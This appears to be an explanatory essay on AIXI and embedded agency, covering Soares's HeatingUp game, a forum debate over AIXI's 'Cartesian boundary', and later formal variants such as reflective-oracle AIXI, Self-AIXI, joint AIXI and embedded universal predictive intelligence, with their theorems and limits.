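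The HeatingUp game is more realistic. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | Rob 2, Omega 2 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |

Working out how to exploit Omega takes a long calculation, which heats Rob's computer. A cautious Omega measures the temperature and defects if the computer gets hot. Rob should therefore cooperate without thinking too hard, and earn 2. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before every action, even cooperating, so it is always hot and earns 1.

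Several readers blamed the robot's wiring, arguing that AIXItl could meet Omega's demand if its output could rewrite the robot's whole memory. Soares replied that a machine that rewrites its own program may no longer be AIXItl after the first step, so the theorems about AIXItl would not apply to it. To get around this, one reader proposed that the robot run each program AIXItl writes until it finishes, then restore AIXItl from a backup. Soares accepted that this might be made to work, but thought it an odd way to study self-modification. Another reader pointed out that people cannot stop their brains from giving off heat either.

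The games show that AIXItl is not the best program one could put in Rob's computer, but they do not show that there is anything it fails to understand. An agent with AIXI's hypotheses could predict exactly what Omega would do for each state of Rob's memory and still be unable to put the memory into the right state.

The rewards in these games also depend on something other than the agent's policy. A device that looked up AIXItl's actions in a table would have the same policy, but it could stay cool, and Omega would treat it differently. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives the two devices the same score because it is defined for environments that respond only to an agent's actions. Soares's examples show that a real machine's environment can also respond to other properties of the machine.

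### An objector finds the boundary

In the discussion of these games, one reader rejected the claim that AIXI could never learn some simple fact about its own body. People can learn such facts, so if Solomonoff induction could not, the reader argued, human learning would have to be uncomputable. The reader had raised this objection many times without a satisfactory answer, and worried that either they or MIRI's researchers had missed something obvious.

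One opponent pointed to the equation, in which future actions appear only as maxima. Another participant noted that AIXI does consider hypotheses in which its actions stop affecting the world at some point and a "successor" machine takes over its limbs. The opponent agreed, but replied that the successor would have to be computable and that AIXI would have no evidence about it until after the change. Soares added that AIXItl might discover that the contents of its memory chips match its calculations, but it still would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from altering them, because its plans assume that the calculations will continue correctly.

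The objector then described the machine step by step, without the phrases "AIXI believes" and "AIXI thinks". A circuit board sits in a room, with sensors and motors connected to a box that performs Solomonoff induction. One of the box's programs simulates the room in detail, including the sensors, the motors, the waste heat and a computable stand-in for the processor. To predict the next percept, the box gives this program an action. The program sets the voltage on the simulated output wire to match the action, then simulates the room until a signal reaches the simulated sensors.

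At that point the objector wrote, "Found the Cartesian boundary!" However faithful the simulation is, the signal never travels from the simulated sensors through the simulated processor to the output wire. The voltage on that wire comes from outside the simulation at each step, so the next action would still arrive even if someone cut the simulated processor in half with a laser. The objector conceded to Soares. As with Chalmers's test for verbal disputes, they could resolve the disagreement once they stopped using the disputed words.

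After a participant asked for an explanation, the objector reread an introduction to AIXI and was no longer sure. Perhaps the programs simulate the whole room, including the processor, and AIXI discards any plan containing an action that the simulated robot does not take. If so, a program could predict that the overheated robot will pull the wrong lever. AIXI would then discard plans in which the robot pulls the correct lever while hot, and running the fan would look worthwhile.

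Hutter's one-line equation supports the concession, because its programs receive the actions as input, but the objector conceded slightly too much. AIXI's hypotheses include a program that reads an action, compares it with what the simulated robot would have done, and prints nothing further if the two differ. The equation gives no weight to futures that a program does not print, so this program counts in favor of running the fan.

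AIXI would still not learn to favour the checking program. A simpler program that skips the comparison starts with more weight and predicts all the same percepts, so it always keeps that advantage. Predicting the robot's actions does not raise the checking program's weight, because AIXI updates weights only on how well programs predict percepts. The claim that AIXI "cannot understand" that heat affects its choices is therefore false if it means that AIXI cannot express this fact, but true if it means that AIXI cannot learn it.

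### A hypothesis class that contains the agent

Later work has changed AIXI's definition to see which of these limits are necessary. Using a reflective oracle avoids the uncomputability problem. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Does this machine output left with a probability above one half?", and the machines in question may consult the same oracle.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the oracle avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. For example, a machine could ask which of its two outputs is more likely and then produce the other one. If the oracle tosses a fair coin, the machine produces each output half the time, so neither output is more likely and neither answer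 is wrong. *Embedded Agency* sums up the method as randomising.

The next step is to let all of AIXI's hypotheses be machines with access to the oracle. To compare two actions, the agent queries the oracle for which is worth more, and the answer is random if they are worth the same. The agent is therefore also a machine with access to the oracle, so it belongs to its own hypothesis class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that this class includes worlds that contain other equally powerful agents.

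Wyeth and colleagues build a class that contains every computable strategy as well as the best strategies for every reasonable set of weights over the class. They also prove that agents that know neither the game nor each other's existence can learn to play well together. These agents use Thompson sampling: they pick a hypothesis at random according to the weights and act for a while as if it were true. In the long run, each agent's strategy is very probably close to the best reply to the others. A suitable oracle is limit-computable, so a program with unlimited time can approximate all of this.

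This refutes the general claim that an agent of AIXI's kind must lack hypotheses about its equals. The claim remains true of AIXI itself, but only because of the class of hypotheses Hutter chose. However, the result requires all the agents to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people.

Reflective oracles do not remove the Cartesian boundary. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* classifies the resulting agent as "decoupled" because its hypotheses are still about an environment outside it. When it plans, it still assumes it will choose the best action later, so it would turn off the fan, as AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent approach to embedded agency, but note that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the agent would do about improving itself.

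### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI replaces the maxima with forecasts. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, gave it two mixtures in 2023: the usual mixture of environments, $\xi$, and a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, which predicts the agent's own actions from its past ones. After a history $h$, Self-AIXI takes the action

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a),$$

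where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes the action $a$ now and later acts as $\zeta$ predicts. Only the current action is a maximum.

This changes what the robot with the fan does. Suppose it has overheated a few times, and $\zeta$ now gives a 90% probability to the robot picking the wrong lever when the thermometer reads hot. A cycle without the fan is then worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and a cycle with the fan is worth 0.9 if the robot picks the correct lever when cool. Self-AIXI therefore keeps the fan on. AIXI lacks a forecast of its own actions in this case, and saying so is more exact than saying that it "does not understand that it is a physical machine".

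Catt and colleagues set out to show that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's over time. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. But their proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is in its class of policies, and they did not construct an interesting class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues did so with reflective oracles, though they left another of the proof's technical conditions unproved. *A Model-Free Universal AI* has Self-AIXI choose at random in a small fraction of cycles, and derives near-optimal performance in the long run without the extra assumptions.

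Wyeth has also proposed a smaller change that leaves the maxima in place. When something interferes with AIXI's computer, the record contains actions that AIXI would not have chosen. Ordinary AIXI treats these actions as if someone else had taken them, and learns nothing about its environment from the fact that it would have chosen differently. Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions, works out what it would have chosen in each past cycle, and compares that with what it saw happen.

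In the fan example, this agent's reconstructed record shows that it chose the correct lever while hot, but its arm pulled the other one. The interference now appears to the agent as part of the environment, so it can learn about it in the usual way. Wyeth proved that if a computable process corrupts this agent's actions, the agent earns the same average reward as an uncorrupted AIXI would in an environment with the same corruption built in.

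Wyeth concludes that engineers could teach such an agent to avoid the anvil. They would first interfere with its computer in small, harmless ways, and it would infer that a heavy blow might interfere with it permanently. The argument is informal and assumes a very good approximation of AIXI. It also leaves open whether the agent would see the value of a faster computer. Even so, it refutes the claim that an agent needs hypotheses about its own computation to protect that computation.

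### One mixture for the agent and the world

A more direct way to put the agent into the world is to have one mixture predict actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Its hypotheses take no actions as input, which is close to how the objector in 2014 thought AIXI's programs might work. The objector was describing a different agent, which nobody had analysed in detail at the time.

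Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on a very simple environment, in which each percept repeats the action before it. This is the two-orb example with the agent's actions in place of the first orb. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns the rule whatever the actions are. They proved that there is a sequence of actions after which joint AIXI's mixture never settles on the rule. The dominance bound does not prevent this because it limits the total loss on actions and percepts together, not the loss on percepts alone.

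The failure is milder than it sounds. Rescaling the mixture's probabilities so that they always add up to one lets it learn this environment and every other deterministic computable one, whatever the actions are. The original mixture therefore leaves part of the probability unassigned rather than coming to expect the wrong percept. The sequence of actions that causes the failure is also uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce it. Their theorem makes a vague complaint about embedded agents precise, but it does not show that the agent would behave badly.

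*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines a single mixture with a hypothesis class that contains the agent. Each hypothesis is a whole "universe" that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The paper obtains a suitable class either from reflective oracles or from the reflective universal inductor, a new predictor that the programs in its own class can consult.

Such an agent treats its own action as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two agents play a game in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent gives a probability $s$ to the other making the same choice, cooperating has an expected value of $2s$ and defecting has an expected value of $s + 3(1 - s) = 3 - 2s$. Cooperating is better if $s$ is above 3/4. Similarity gets more weight from the start,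 because a program that describes one agent and uses the description twice is shorter than a program that describes two unrelated agents.

An agent like this comes much closer than AIXI to understanding, in the ordinary sense, that it has a copy. It has hypotheses that contain both agents, learns how similar they are, and acts on the similarity. Whether it acts well depends partly on a dispute in decision theory, as in Newcomb's problem with a copied AIXI. A causal decision theorist would say the agent should defect.

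The agent still keeps part of the boundary between itself and the world when it plans. To find its best plan, it replaces the mixture's forecast of its own actions with the policy it is evaluating. It may have learned that it picks the wrong lever when hot, but it still gives the highest value to a plan in which it picks the correct one, so it turns off the fan. The paper also describes agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and learn a policy instead of planning in full. An agent benefits from knowing its own weaknesses only if it uses that knowledge when it plans.
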